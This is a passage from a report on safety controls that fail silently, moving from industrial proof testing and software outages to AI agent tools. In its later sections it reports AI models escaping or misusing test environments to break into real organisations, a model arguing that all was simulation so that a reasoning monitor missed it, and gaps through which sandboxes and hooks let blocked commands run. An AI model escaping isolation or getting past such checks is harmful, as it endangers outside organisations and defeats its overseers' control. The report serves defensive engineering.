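| Hour | 0.0006% | Once in 350,000 years | 0.6 requests a year |

Yearly tests might do for the file store, but the filter needs a test every hour to get below one missed request a year.

The last column assumes that missed requests go unnoticed until the next test. In a chemical plant, the first missed demand may cause an explosion. The British safety regulator, HSE, therefore restricts the formula to controls needed at most once a year. Its *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* also gives a rule of thumb: the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1, so that a test finds the failure before the control is needed. For the filter, this means testing much more often than every five minutes, which amounts to constant monitoring.

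Most proof tests find nothing. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, a component would pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one. When a test does fail, the control has on average not been working for half the time between tests, so somebody should check what got through since the last successful test.

### Software fails when something changes

The formula assumes that failures come at a constant rate and that a repaired control is as good as new. This is reasonable for a valve that corrodes, but the six lines of code in the file store's check don't wear out, and their fault had been there since they were written. GitLab's backups stopped working because the copying tool's version didn't match the database's, and Equifax's inspection device stopped working on its certificate's expiry date.

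Suppose the company changes the file store's software or settings 50 times a year, and one change in 100 breaks the permission check. With monthly tests, the check is broken for about 7.6 days a year on average. If a test runs ten minutes after every change, that falls to five minutes a year. Testing after every change takes about four times as many tests, but it cuts the time the check is broken by a factor of more than 2,000.

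A single change can also disable a system and its backups together. Grafana Labs' *How we use metamonitoring Prometheus servers to monitor all other Prometheus servers* (2021) describes alarm systems with duplicates in Europe and the US. Complete outages are rare but often follow a new configuration, because the company generally installs it everywhere at once. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate a similar effect for a group of three sensors that needs at least two to work. If 10% of failures hit all three together, these shared failures account for about 87% of the group's downtime.

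Engineers should test a control after every update or change of settings, including changes to other programs the control depends on. They can find expiry problems in advance by setting the clock on a test copy forward by a month and seeing what stops working. They also need to test at regular intervals, because a policy service can hang even when nobody has changed anything.

### Tests that miss some failures

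The formula also assumes that a test reveals every failure. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls this assumption "overly optimistic" for many applications. In an example in HSE's appendix, a safety valve has 0.016 dangerous failures a year, and the plant shuts down for a full test every four years. The valve is then unavailable 3.2% of the time. Moving the valve a little every three months reveals some failures, such as a valve that sticks, and reduces this to 1.5%. But it can't reveal a valve that doesn't close completely. Even if the operators moved the valve every hour, it would still be unavailable at least 1.4% of the time.

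A formula from exida, a safety consultancy, makes it possible to compare better tests with more frequent ones. Write C for the share of failures that a test can reveal, and M for the time until someone replaces the control or tests it completely:

```
share of the time dead ≈ C × λT/2 + (1 − C) × λM/2
```

If a weekly test reveals 90% of the failures of the control that fails once in ten years, the control will not be working for about 5.1% of a ten-year period. That is slightly worse than with a perfect test once a year. Testing daily would only reduce the figure to 5.0%. Once tests are frequent, adding a different kind of test is more useful than running the same one more often.

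HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists reasons why tests miss failures. Testing destroys some equipment, such as a canister that releases powder to suppress an explosion, and some tests would expose workers to toxic or flammable materials. Tests can also cause failures. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 4. Testing and Maintenance*, mention mistakes people make during a test or when restoring the equipment afterwards. In software, an engineer might turn off a firewall rule for a test and forget to turn it back on.

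Some failures are also intermittent. The Therac-25 skipped its turntable check on one pass in 256. A tester who tried a forbidden treatment at random moments would have needed about 765 attempts for a 95% chance of finding the fault.

### A harmless input that the control must block

Antivirus software has a standard proof test. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006) compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to check the smoke detector. Researchers agreed instead on a harmless 68-character file that antivirus programs treat as a virus. They made it short enough for a helpdesk worker to read out over the phone. If a user saves the file and nothing happens, the scanner is probably off or missing. EICAR also offers the file inside a zip archive and inside a nested archive, to test how deep the scanner looks.

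The test is free and takes a minute, but it covers very little. *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), from the industry testing body AMTSO, says that a pass shows only that a scanner is installed and "awake", not that it is configured properly or detects any real virus. Scanners look for the test file's exact characters, whereas they find much modern malware by its behaviour. A scanner whose virus list is a year old could therefore still pass. A failed result isn't conclusive either, since manufacturers don't have to support the file. AV-Comparatives' *Product-specific AV test files and URLs to verify product functionality* lists separate tests that some manufacturers provide for other functions, such as web filters.

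A worm called Bat/Bwg.a began with the same characters as the EICAR test file, and many scanners reported it as the harmless test file. In 2003, EICAR tightened the definition so that only blank characters may follow the test text and the file may have at most 128 characters. A control that treats test inputs differently from real ones can give attackers a way to bypass it.

The file store could test its check with an account that has no rights. Every ten minutes, the account tries to delete a folder made for this purpose. (The manual of one sandbox for AI agents suggests a similar probe.) The test should look for the folder afterwards instead of trusting the reply. It also needs a permitted deletion for comparison, because a forbidden one fails for the wrong reason if the whole store is down:

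| Forbidden deletion | Permitted deletion | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Goes through | The check works |
| Goes through | Goes through | The check has failed open |
| Blocked | Blocked | The check has failed closed, or the store is down |

This would have revealed the hung policy service within about ten minutes on Monday. But it would miss a fault that affects only Ben's account or only the accounts folder. There seem to be no figures on how many failed controls such probes have found.

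### An alarm that never stops

Engineers can tell a quiet alarm system from a broken one by adding one alert that is always on. If it stops, something in the alarm system has broken. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* gives the steps for Prometheus, a widely used monitoring program:

1. Write a rule whose condition is always true. In Prometheus this can be just the number 1.
2. Send the resulting alert to a service outside the company every few minutes.
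3. Set that service to notify an engineer if the alert doesn't arrive on time.

Grafana Labs sends a test alert every 15 minutes by the same route as real ones, through the service that calls engineers at night. An outside service raises the alarm if it receives nothing for an hour. A shorter limit would reveal failures sooner but cause more false alarms. For scheduled jobs, the Prometheus documentation recommends allowing time for at least two full runs. For example, it suggests a ten-hour limit for a job that starts every four hours and takes one hour.

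This test finds any break along the route, including the loss of the company's internet connection. The runbook Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog* lists wrong settings, bad credentials and firewalls as likely causes of a break. The test requires one rule and an outside service. A Red Hat bug report describes a test run in which the alert appears to have vanished for about two minutes, and the test reported a possible outage of Prometheus. One report doesn't show how many outages this method finds in general.

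Monitoring a constant alert can't reveal a mistake in the other rules. If the alert for a full disk refers to a disk that no longer exists, it will never go off, but the constant alert will continue as usual. Engineers can test each rule by giving it made-up measurements and checking which alerts result. Packt's *Unit-testing alerting rules* recommends keeping these tests and rerunning them, because a rule that passes once may stop working after someone edits it.

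The constant alert is also useless if nobody would notice it stopping. *Always Firing Alerts*, from the manual of the database company Yellowbrick, describes one designed to send no notifications, to avoid unnecessary noise. An administrator finds out that it has stopped only by looking, or by setting up a recipient that detects when its notifications are missing.

GitLab's backup job sent an email only after a failure. If it had instead reported each successful backup to an outside service, that service would have raised an alarm within a day or two when reports were missing.

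### Restoring a backup before it is needed

In a restore drill, an engineer or a scheduled program loads the latest backup onto a spare machine, starts the database, and compares the number of records and the newest entry with the original. The drill also measures how long recovery takes. It is one of the few proof tests that can come very close to a real demand, because engineers can test the restore without destroying the original disk.

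A restore drill finds empty files, a wrong version of the copying tool, and a lost encryption key. It doesn't detect data that was left out of the backup unless the comparison covers everything the company needs. It also doesn't show whether an attacker who gets into the main server could delete the backups. The drill requires a machine with enough space and a few hours of computing, and it creates a second copy of private data that needs protection.

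At GitLab, a restore drill or a check of the backup files' size would have revealed the problem on the first day. But a backup of the right size can still be unusable, and the only way to find out is to restore it.

### Breaking something on purpose

The file store's check works whenever the policy service answers, so a tester who sends Ben's forbidden request while the service is running sees a refusal. To find the fault in line 6, the tester has to stop the policy service before sending the request, a technique called fault injection. The tester should also try other faults, such as a refused connection or a nonsensical reply, because the check may handle each differently.

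Xu and colleagues used the same method to confirm the wrong settings they had found by reading code. For HDFS, which stores files across many machines, they entered wrong settings for the switch to a standby server, started the system normally, and then killed the main server to see if the standby took over. This way, they confirmed latent configuration errors in 37 settings across six programs.

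Fault injection can also test the warnings. In *Proactive detection of inadequate diagnostic messages for software configuration errors*, Zhang and Ernst (2015) put wrong settings into programs and checked whether the error messages were missing or ambiguous.

The method suits error handlers particularly well, since they run only when something goes wrong. It misses any fault that the tester didn't think of causing. Running it on a test copy takes little more than setup time. Running it on the live system also tests the real connections and settings, but a control that fails open will let everyone in during the test, and one that fails closed will stop people's work.

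### Testing the tests

A set of tests can pass for years without checking an important part of the program. Mutation testing looks for such gaps. A tool makes one small change to the program, called a mutant, and runs all the tests to see whether any of them detects the change by failing. If they all pass, the mutant has survived, and the tests probably don't cover that part of the program.

Suppose the file store has two tests, one showing that Ana may delete a folder and one showing that Ben may not. The policy service responds normally in both.

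| Change to the permission check | Ana's test | Ben's test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 3 returns "allowed" without asking | Passes | Fails | Detected |
| Line 3 waits 20 seconds instead of 2 | Passes | Passes | Survives |
| Line 6 returns "denied" | Passes | Passes | Survives |

The last mutant is the repaired version, in which the check fails closed. It passes the same tests as the dangerous version, so the company can't tell from its test results which one it is running. A third test, in which the policy service doesn't answer, would distinguish them.

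The method might have helped CrowdStrike too. All its early tests had a wildcard in the 21st field, so a mutant that skipped the comparison for that field would have survived, and someone could have asked why.

Mutation testing reveals gaps in tests, but a new test is then needed to find any fault. It can't alter a check that nobody wrote, and it doesn't cover settings on the live system. It is also slow. If a program has 1,000 mutants and the tests take a minute to run, testing every mutant takes almost 17 hours, so it makes sense to start with the code for permissions and other controls. Some mutants behave just like the original program, and a person has to identify them.

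The same idea works for a whole control. An engineer can switch off the permission check on a test copy and see if the ten-minute probe raises an alarm.

### Checking settings at start-up

The best time to find a wrong setting is when the program starts, because the administrator who entered it is probably still at the keyboard. A program can refuse any name or value it doesn't recognise. If Squid had done this, it would have rejected "yes" instead of treating it as "off". But a misspelt address for a standby database looks like any other address, so the program has to try connecting to it.

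Xu and colleagues built PCheck, a tool that writes such checks automatically. One of their examples is the MySQL setting for the error log's location.

1. PCheck finds the place where the program loads the setting.
2. It follows the value through the code to the instruction that uses it, which here opens the log file.
3. It replaces this instruction with a harmless one that tests whether the program could open the file.
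4. At the end of start-up, the program runs the check and reports any error.

The researchers tried PCheck on 58 real errors, the 37 from their own study and 21 that had caused failures for users.

| Type of error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Wrong type or format, such as text instead of a number | 14 of 14 |
| Unknown option or value out of range | 6 of 6 |
| Wrong file or folder | 14 of 19 |
| Other | 10 of 19 |
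| Total | 44 of 58 (76%) |

An older tool detected 26 of the 58. The checks took less than a second at start-up in all six programs, and developers had to write 4 to 31 lines per program to set up PCheck. By comparison, one wrong file path in Squid, used only when the program started a new log file, caused more than seven hours of downtime and took 48 hours to diagnose.

Xu and colleagues also ran the checks on 830 configuration files from mailing lists and help forums. PCheck reported 282 true errors and only three false alarms. However, about two thirds of the 282 were errors only on the researchers' machines, for example because a file didn't exist there. Xu and colleagues say these settings were probably correct on the original machines.

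PCheck's main limitation for safety controls is that it looks for settings that cause an error when the program uses them. A setting that makes a control too permissive usually causes no error. PayPal's value of 1 for the name check was valid, as was "Always Execute" on MSI's motherboards. For a file, PCheck tests only whether it is accessible, so it would probably have accepted Equifax's expired certificate. To find such settings, someone still has to send the control an input that it should block.

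### Tests for the six accidents

For most of the controls that failed at Equifax, GitLab and elsewhere, it's easy to name a test that would have revealed the problem:

| Case | Test | Earliest it could have found the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Several hundred attempts to start a treatment with the turntable in the wrong position | Before the first patient |
| Equifax | A harmless imitation of an attack over an encrypted connection | When the certificate expired |
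| GitLab | A restore drill | The first failed backup |
| 737 MAX | Two different vane readings on a jet without the optional indicator | Before the first delivery |
| Meta | A simulated command that would disconnect the network | Unknown, like the bug |
| CrowdStrike | A rule with a specific pattern in the 21st field | February 2024 |

None of these tests looks expensive compared with the accident, but the table was written with hindsight. CrowdStrike did test its new type of rule, though nobody there knew to test the 21st field.

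## Where has this happened in AI agent tools?

The documented cases involve four kinds of control: sandboxes, hooks, data or content filters, and isolated test environments. Many come from Claude Code. Anthropic publishes the code of its sandbox and describes in its manual what happens when a control breaks, so outsiders can find faults that they couldn't see in a closed product. The number of cases therefore doesn't mean that Claude Code's controls are worse than its rivals'.

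### A sandbox that can't start

A team can share a settings file that turns on Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands, but the result depends on the machine. macOS has the necessary software built in. Linux needs two extra programs, bubblewrap and socat. On Windows the sandbox runs only inside WSL2, a Linux system within Windows. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it:

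| Machine | Setting | Where commands run |
|---|---|---|
| Mac | On | In the sandbox |
| Linux with both programs | On | In the sandbox |
| Linux without bubblewrap | On | Outside |
| Windows without WSL2 | On | Outside |

The manual doesn't make clear whether the user finds out. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* states that Claude Code shows a warning first. The October 2026 version describes the same default but doesn't mention a warning, though the product may well still show one. Even if it does, a developer who starts the agent and leaves it to work overnight could easily miss a message at start-up.

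For organisations that require the sandbox, Anthropic suggests the `failIfUnavailable` setting, which makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox is unavailable. But a company that applies the setting to every computer also stops Claude Code from running on its Windows machines, so it has to exclude those machines or move their users to WSL2.

The setting only helps when the sandbox can't start. If a working sandbox blocks a command, Claude may try to run it again outside the sandbox, which normally prompts the user for approval. But if the user has a rule that allows every command starting with `curl`, a download tool, the rule also allows the second attempt without a prompt. Someone who wrote that rule because the sandbox limits where `curl` can connect may not expect this. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents these second attempts, but until version 2.1.285, a project's settings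 file could override that choice in the user's own settings.

The manual recommends a small proof test. The user asks Claude to run a few commands, one of which tries to create an empty file called `sandbox-probe` in the user's home directory. Sandboxed commands normally can't write there, so if the file appears, the sandbox probably isn't working. The test can give a false alarm if the user types the command into Claude Code directly, since such commands usually run outside the sandbox, or if the user approves a request from Claude to repeat the blocked command outside the sandbox.

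If a user forbids sandboxed commands to read a file and then tests this with a shell command, the test passes, but it shows only that shell commands are blocked. The rule doesn't apply to Claude's own file-reading tool, which follows a separate set of permissions.

A newer feature of the sandbox can fail visibly or silently, depending on the user's mistake. It hides passwords and access tokens by giving each command a placeholder, and a proxy (a program that passes on network traffic) inserts the real value on the way to a permitted site. If the user forgets to let the proxy open encrypted traffic, the placeholder goes out unchanged and the login fails, which prompts the user to look for the reason. But if the user gives a search pattern for the secret in a file and the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code skips the file by default. On Linux, commands can then read the real secret, and logins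 work as usual. Anthropic chose this default because a secret may be missing for good reasons, and it recommends blocking the file if the pattern might be wrong.

### An empty list that opened the network

A user can give the sandbox a list of domains that commands may contact. In autumn 2025, someone who wanted no network access at all would have written an empty list:

```json
"allowedDomains": []
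```

The library behind the sandbox, called sandbox-runtime, then checked the length of the list:

```javascript
const needsNetworkProxy = allowedDomains.length > 0
```

The proxy's job is to let through connections to permitted domains. If there are none, nobody needs a proxy, so this line answers the question in its name correctly. But the library used the same answer to decide whether to restrict the network in the first place. An empty list has length 0, and 0 is not greater than 0, so the library set no restriction:

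| `allowedDomains` | Intended | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Not set | Open network | Open network |
| `["example.com"]` | Only example.com | Only example.com |
| `[]` | No network | Open network |

The strictest setting had the same effect as no setting. A tester who allowed one domain and then tried another would have been blocked and concluded that the restriction worked. The fix separated two decisions: the library now restricts the network whenever the user has configured it, and starts the proxy only if there are domains to allow.

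The fix came in version 0.0.16 of the library and reached Claude Code on 26 November 2025, in version 2.0.55. The public record, CVE-2025-66479, followed on 4 December. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a page in the company's vulnerability database, credits the GitHub user bendrucker with reporting the flaw and classifies it as CWE-693, "Protection Mechanism Failure", the broad label that MITRE discourages. CWE-636 wouldn't fit much better, because the program misread a valid setting without any error occurring while it ran.

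The severity scores are hard to reconcile. CVSS, the usual scoring system, runs from 0 to 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) gives 1.8, which counts as low, and GitLab gives 2.3 under an older version of CVSS. *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) from Tenable, a security company, lists both 1.8 and, under another older version, 10.

| | Score of 1.8 | Score of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker is | On the same machine | Anywhere on the network |
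| Privileges the attacker needs first | High | None |
| Leak of secrets | Minor | None |
| Damage to data or service | None | Severe |

Neither score describes the flaw very well. The score of 10 is based on the assumption that no secrets leak, although sending secrets out is the most obvious thing harmful code could do with an open network. The score of 1.8 correctly reflects that the flaw does nothing unless harmful code gets into the sandbox, but people use a sandbox because they think that might happen. Neither score reflects whether users knew that the network was open.

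That last point is the subject of the dispute over disclosure. Anthropic gave the CVE number to the library, where the faulty line was, and not to Claude Code. Claude Code's release notes mentioned a repair to the way the proxy looks up names, with no hint of a security problem. The researcher Aonan Guan objects in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* that most Claude Code users have never heard of the library. He says that a team using an empty list between 20 October and 26 November "had no way to know the sandbox was effectively off" and heard nothing about it afterwards. (Anthropic's reply in the same article is about a second flaw, which it says it had fixed before Guan reported it.)

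Guan seems right about the users. Anthropic fixed the flaw within days, and anyone who updated was safe from then on. But a team that had relied on the empty list for 37 days also needed to check what data had left its machines in that time, and it could only do that if somebody told it about the flaw.

The list of allowed domains still starts out empty, and Claude Code normally prompts the user when a command needs a new domain. `bypassPermissions` mode skips most such prompts and allows domains outside the list. An empty list leaves the network open in this mode too, but the manual now documents this. The `strictAllowlist` setting, available since version 2.1.219, blocks everything outside the list in every mode. It has no effect in a project's settings file, so a team that shares it that way gets no protection from it.

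### Hooks that let the action through

Suppose the company with the file store also uses Claude Code and wants to stop it from deleting whole folders. A programmer writes a hook that runs before each shell command:

```bash
1  cmd=$(jq -r .tool_input.command)
2  if [[ "$cmd" == *"rm -rf"* ]]; then
3      echo "Deleting folders is not allowed" >&2
4      exit 2
5  fi
6  exit 0
```

Line 1 uses a program called jq to extract the command from the data that Claude Code sends. If the command contains `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, line 4 ends the script with exit code 2. An exit code is a number that a program returns to report how it went. Claude Code blocks the command if the code is 2. With any other code, the hook doesn't block anything by default, and Claude Code applies its usual permission rules, under which the user may get a prompt or the command may run at once.

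Unix programs conventionally report a failure with exit code 1. If a programmer follows this convention and writes `exit 1` in line 4, the hook reports an error for every deletion but doesn't block any of them. Anthropic warns about this in the manual. Programmers made a similar mistake with OpenSSL when they misjudged which return values meant failure.

Since version 2.1.295, the hook's author can set `onFailure` to "block". This catches many faults, but not all:

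| What is wrong | Exit code | By default | With `onFailure: "block"` | Notice by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The script crashes | 1, for example | Not blocked | Blocked | Yes |
| The path to the script has a typo | 127, for example | Not blocked | Blocked | Yes |
| The script hangs | None | Not blocked after the timeout | Blocked | Not documented |
| jq is not installed | 0 | Not blocked | Not blocked | No |
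| The hook's filter matches no tool | None, it never runs | Not blocked | Not blocked | No |

Claude Code reports the failures in the first two rows, but the fourth is silent. Without jq, line 1 produces an error message and empty text, and the script carries on. The empty text doesn't contain `rm -rf`, so the script reaches line 6 and reports success. Claude Code then leaves the error message out of the transcript, and the user can see it only by turning on a debug log. Because the script has reported success, `onFailure` doesn't apply. Adding `|| exit 2` to the end of line 1 would make the hook block whenever jq fails.

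The failure in the last row is also silent. A hook's author can restrict it to certain tools by name. A tool from an outside program has a long name such as `mcp__memory__create_entities`, in which "memory" is the program. Claude Code compares the filter with each tool's full name, so the filter `mcp__memory` matches none of that program's tools and the hook never runs, even though the filter looks as if it covers them all. The correct filter is `mcp__memory__.*`.

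Both of these are mistakes by the user, but hooks can also fail to protect users who have made no mistake. Claude has a second tool for starting shell commands, called Monitor. Hooks for ordinary shell commands have also run for commands started through Monitor only since version 2.1.314. Before that, a hook's author could have tested it on ordinary commands, seen it block every one, and still missed the gap.

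On Windows, installing the version-control tool Git can weaken some hooks. If a computer doesn't have Git Bash, a Unix-style shell that comes with Git, these hooks block the command when they crash. Once someone installs Git for Windows, a crash no longer blocks the command. A company that tests its hooks only after editing them would not notice, because nobody has edited the hooks or their settings.

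Claude Code also limits the number of hooks from skills, which are packages of instructions that add abilities to the agent. Since version 2.1.304, the skills from one source can register up to 1,024 hooks per session. A skill that exceeds the limit still runs, but without any of its own hooks. To find out, the user has to notice that they are missing from the `/hooks` list or check the debug log. Few users will reach the limit, but those who do might learn of it only when a hook fails to run.

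These defaults matter more in long sessions, because one fault can affect every action. In issue 81458 on Claude Code's public tracker, a user reported 6,865 missed hook runs in one session. We can't tell from a single report how often this happens. Even if every missed run had produced a notice, hardly anyone would have read thousands of them.

Users of Cursor, another programming agent, have reported that it allowed commands after a hook returned a malformed or cut-off reply. If so, Cursor treated an unreadable reply as permission, much as the file store treated a missing one.

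In the Claude Code manual, Anthropic advises against relying on a hook's filter for rules that must always hold and recommends permission rules instead. Claude Code can't always determine which programs a shell command will start. When it can't, it runs the hook to be safe, but Anthropic still calls the filter "best-effort".

### Filters for data and content

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search and summarise a company's email. Administrators can label emails "confidential" and set a data-loss policy that bars Copilot from using them. In January 2026, Microsoft found that Copilot was summarising labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite the policy. Microsoft blamed a code error and began to roll out a fix in February.

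The policy was switched on throughout, and a summary of a confidential email looks like any other summary. An administrator who tested the policy with a labelled email in the inbox would probably have found that it worked. Microsoft pointed out that Copilot only showed people emails they were already allowed to read. So the mailbox permissions still worked, and only the additional control on Copilot had failed. That limits the harm, but companies had set the policy because they wanted more protection than mailbox permissions gave them.

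Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's models for other companies, fails open by design, and Microsoft documents this. A filter checks prompts and answers for violence, hate and other harmful content. If the filter is down or takes too long, the service returns the model's answer unfiltered. The reply has the usual success code and an entry showing that the filter did not run.

Whether this failure is silent depends on the customer's program. If the program shows every answer that the filter hasn't marked as violent, it will show all answers when the filter is down, because nothing gets marked. To notice the failure, the program has to check for the extra entry, and its author has to know that such an entry exists. This is close to an unchecked return value, except that the program does check whether the filter found a problem, just not whether the filter ran.

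### Test environments that were online

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can break into computer systems. They usually do this in a simulated network with no internet connection, so that the model can't attack anyone real. The model runs without some of its usual safeguards, because the purpose is to find out what it can do. The isolation is therefore the main protection for outsiders.

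On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that this isolation had failed. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the environments. Anthropic had told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about it. In three incidents, a model went online and got into the systems of a real organisation.

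On 21 July, OpenAI reported that its models had broken out of a test environment. The report prompted Anthropic to look through its own records, where it found the failure.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Earliest known incident |
| April | Earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic found first |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | It identifies three incidents |
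| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| August | It finds records that the review missed, and with them the January incident |

Environments with an open connection were therefore in use over about six months, though it's unclear whether the connection was open all that time. None of the organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything.

The first review also failed silently. It covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet, but it missed other runs that had been online. Anthropic found these while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. It then searched about 481 million records, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known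 incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents was a useful check, because a search that missed them would have been poor evidence that there were no more.

The three incidents in the first review involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The isolation was broken in many runs, but demands on it were rare. A random sample of 1,000 run records would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. A single attempt to open an outside website from inside an affected environment would have revealed the fault before the first test. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped.

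Monitoring the tests is difficult. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the logs of a hacking exercise are full of attacks by design, so an alarm that reacts to attacks goes off constantly. An alarm for outside connections would be simpler in an environment that should have none. But Irregular says some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers have it too. In those tests, the alarm would have to distinguish permitted connections from forbidden ones.

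In some runs, the model worked out that a target was real and wrote this in its reasoning, which Anthropic stores. This was a clear sign of the failure, but nobody was reading the reasoning at the time. It did not alert the organisations that relied on the isolation, just as "ben delete allowed" did not alert Ana.

Anthropic has also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed one of the three, even while running normally. The model had argued at length that everything around it was a simulation, and the monitor accepted this.

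In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to model misbehaviour. It has since revised this view because the models had ignored strong evidence that they were online. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. As at Equifax, repairing the control fixes only part of the problem.

Irregular had also tested models for other companies. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had got into another company's systems during a test. The blogger Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson, who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for the internet access. In a post from the same week, Willison (2026) quotes a similar explanation from OpenAI for one of its own tests, in which the name of an invented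 target happened to match a real website. Irregular said it had no "current open issues", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). In the statements quoted, neither Meta nor OpenAI said how long the connection had been open.

The accounts differ on how many faults there were. Irregular traces the public disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario. Anthropic describes several incidents, each in a different scenario. The Record, a news site, notes that Irregular's account examines only the scenario with the matching name. Irregular's and Anthropic's statements may both be true, since one open connection could have enabled all the incidents. But someone who read only Irregular's account would think a better name for the target would have solved most of the problem. The name explains why a model attacked that particular company, but not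 why the model could reach the internet.

Irregular blames the matching name on "human oversight" and, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, gives few details of the repairs. Irregular switched off the affected test and reviewed the logs. It also plans to document each test's set-up with its customers, so that both agree on what is connected, and to recheck names before every run. Outside testers must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run unreleased models without safeguards. METR will investigate independently under an initial eight-week agreement.

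Two other incidents from the same summer look similar but were not silent failures:

- In the case that prompted Anthropic's review, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability to get out of their test environment. They defeated a control that was working as designed.
- In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude model took unauthorised actions online. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had given it internet access on purpose, so there was no isolation to fail.

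A check that tried to open an outside website would have exposed only one of these incidents, the misconfiguration. The attempt would have failed in OpenAI's case, as it should, and succeeded in the British case, where outside access was planned. News reports often grouped the incidents as models that hacked somebody during testing. Fortune (2026), for example, calls Meta's case one of "a string of similar admissions". The incidents were similar for the people who were attacked.

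### Bugs, defaults and mistakes

In some cases the control had a bug, in others it behaved as documented, and in the rest someone had set it up incorrectly.

| Case | Kind | Silent? |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox can't start | Documented default | Not if a warning appears and someone sees it |
| Empty list of domains, 2025 | Bug | Yes |
| `strictAllowlist` in a project's settings file | User's mistake | Probably |
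| Hook crashes or its path is wrong | Documented default after a user's mistake | No, a notice appears |
| Hook without jq, or with a filter that matches nothing | User's mistake | Yes |
| Hook that didn't run for Monitor | Gap in the product | Yes |
| Cursor hook with an unreadable reply | Bug, according to users | Unclear |
| Copilot and labelled emails | Bug | Yes |
| Azure OpenAI's filter is down | Documented default | Only if the customer's program ignores the notice |
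| Test environments with internet access | Mistake by the testers and their customers | Yes |

The bugs and most of the mistakes were silent, while the documented defaults mostly come with some kind of notice. This difference is partly due to how the cases were found. A company that documents how its product fails has thought about failure and is more likely to have added a warning. The table also can't include undocumented defaults that nobody has discovered.

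Documentation is also weaker than a warning. Developers can read in Anthropic's manual that the sandbox may not start on some machines, but they can't learn from it that the sandbox didn't start on their own laptop because someone forgot to install bubblewrap.

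## Which lessons carry over to AI agent tools, and which do not?

Older fields give three main pieces of advice about silent failures: enforce rules in code, make every failure obvious, and write down what must be true so that someone can test it. Several studies from 2026 tried this advice on AI agents. Enforcement in code worked well, although existing controls can enforce few of the rules people write. Warnings worked poorly with most models because the agents read them and carried on. Testing is as necessary as before, but agents differ from valves and backup jobs in ways that change what to test and how often.

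### Rules in prose and rules in code

Many teams write security rules for their coding agent in a text file, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md for many other agents. The file is part of the model's input, and how the agent follows the rules depends on the model. A permission rule in the harness settings blocks a command regardless of the model's output, so the obvious advice is to move the rules there.

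Claude Code's built-in controls can seldom enforce the whole of a written security rule. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files in August 2026 and extracted the sentences with words such as "never" and "must". A language model identified 870 security rules among them and matched 144 (16.6%) to a built-in control in Claude Code, but it counted too many matches. Two security practitioners checked a sample of 180 sentences, and the estimate fell to 4.4% when the control had to cover the whole rule.

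| Rule | Matching control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do not run `rails credentials` | Yes | A permission rule can block this command |
| Commit and push only when asked | Yes | Claude Code can prompt the user before the command |
| Never commit secrets | No | No built-in control reads what is in a commit |
| Run `npm publish` only for a release | No | The control sees the command but not the reason for it |

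A hook or a scanner could enforce some of the other rules, but Yan did not count these tools because someone has to write them first. The wording of a rule also doesn't show whether a control enforces it. By the model's estimate, 23% of the "never" rules and 19% of the "do not" rules had a matching control. A developer who writes "never commit secrets" gets no warning that nothing enforces the rule. If the developer believes that something does, the rule has been failing silently since it was written.

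The 4.4% is the share of rules that the existing settings could enforce. It doesn't measure how many rules go unenforced, since some teams may have checks outside the file. The files came mostly from new and little-known projects, and Yan's search missed about a third of the security rules in them.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested whether the text file itself restrains an agent. The tasks tempted three agents to misbehave: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and OpenCode, an open-source agent running a DeepSeek model. In one set of tasks, an address rejected the agent's request, but the documentation mentioned an older address, marked "do not use", that would have accepted it. Other sets offered a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction to send off an access token, and an invented software package. Some runs had a rules file of about 300 words, some had a neutral file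 of similar length, and some had no file. For the first three temptations, a simple filter called a gate could block forbidden requests and log them. Dhuri turned off the agents' permission prompts to measure the file's effect on its own.

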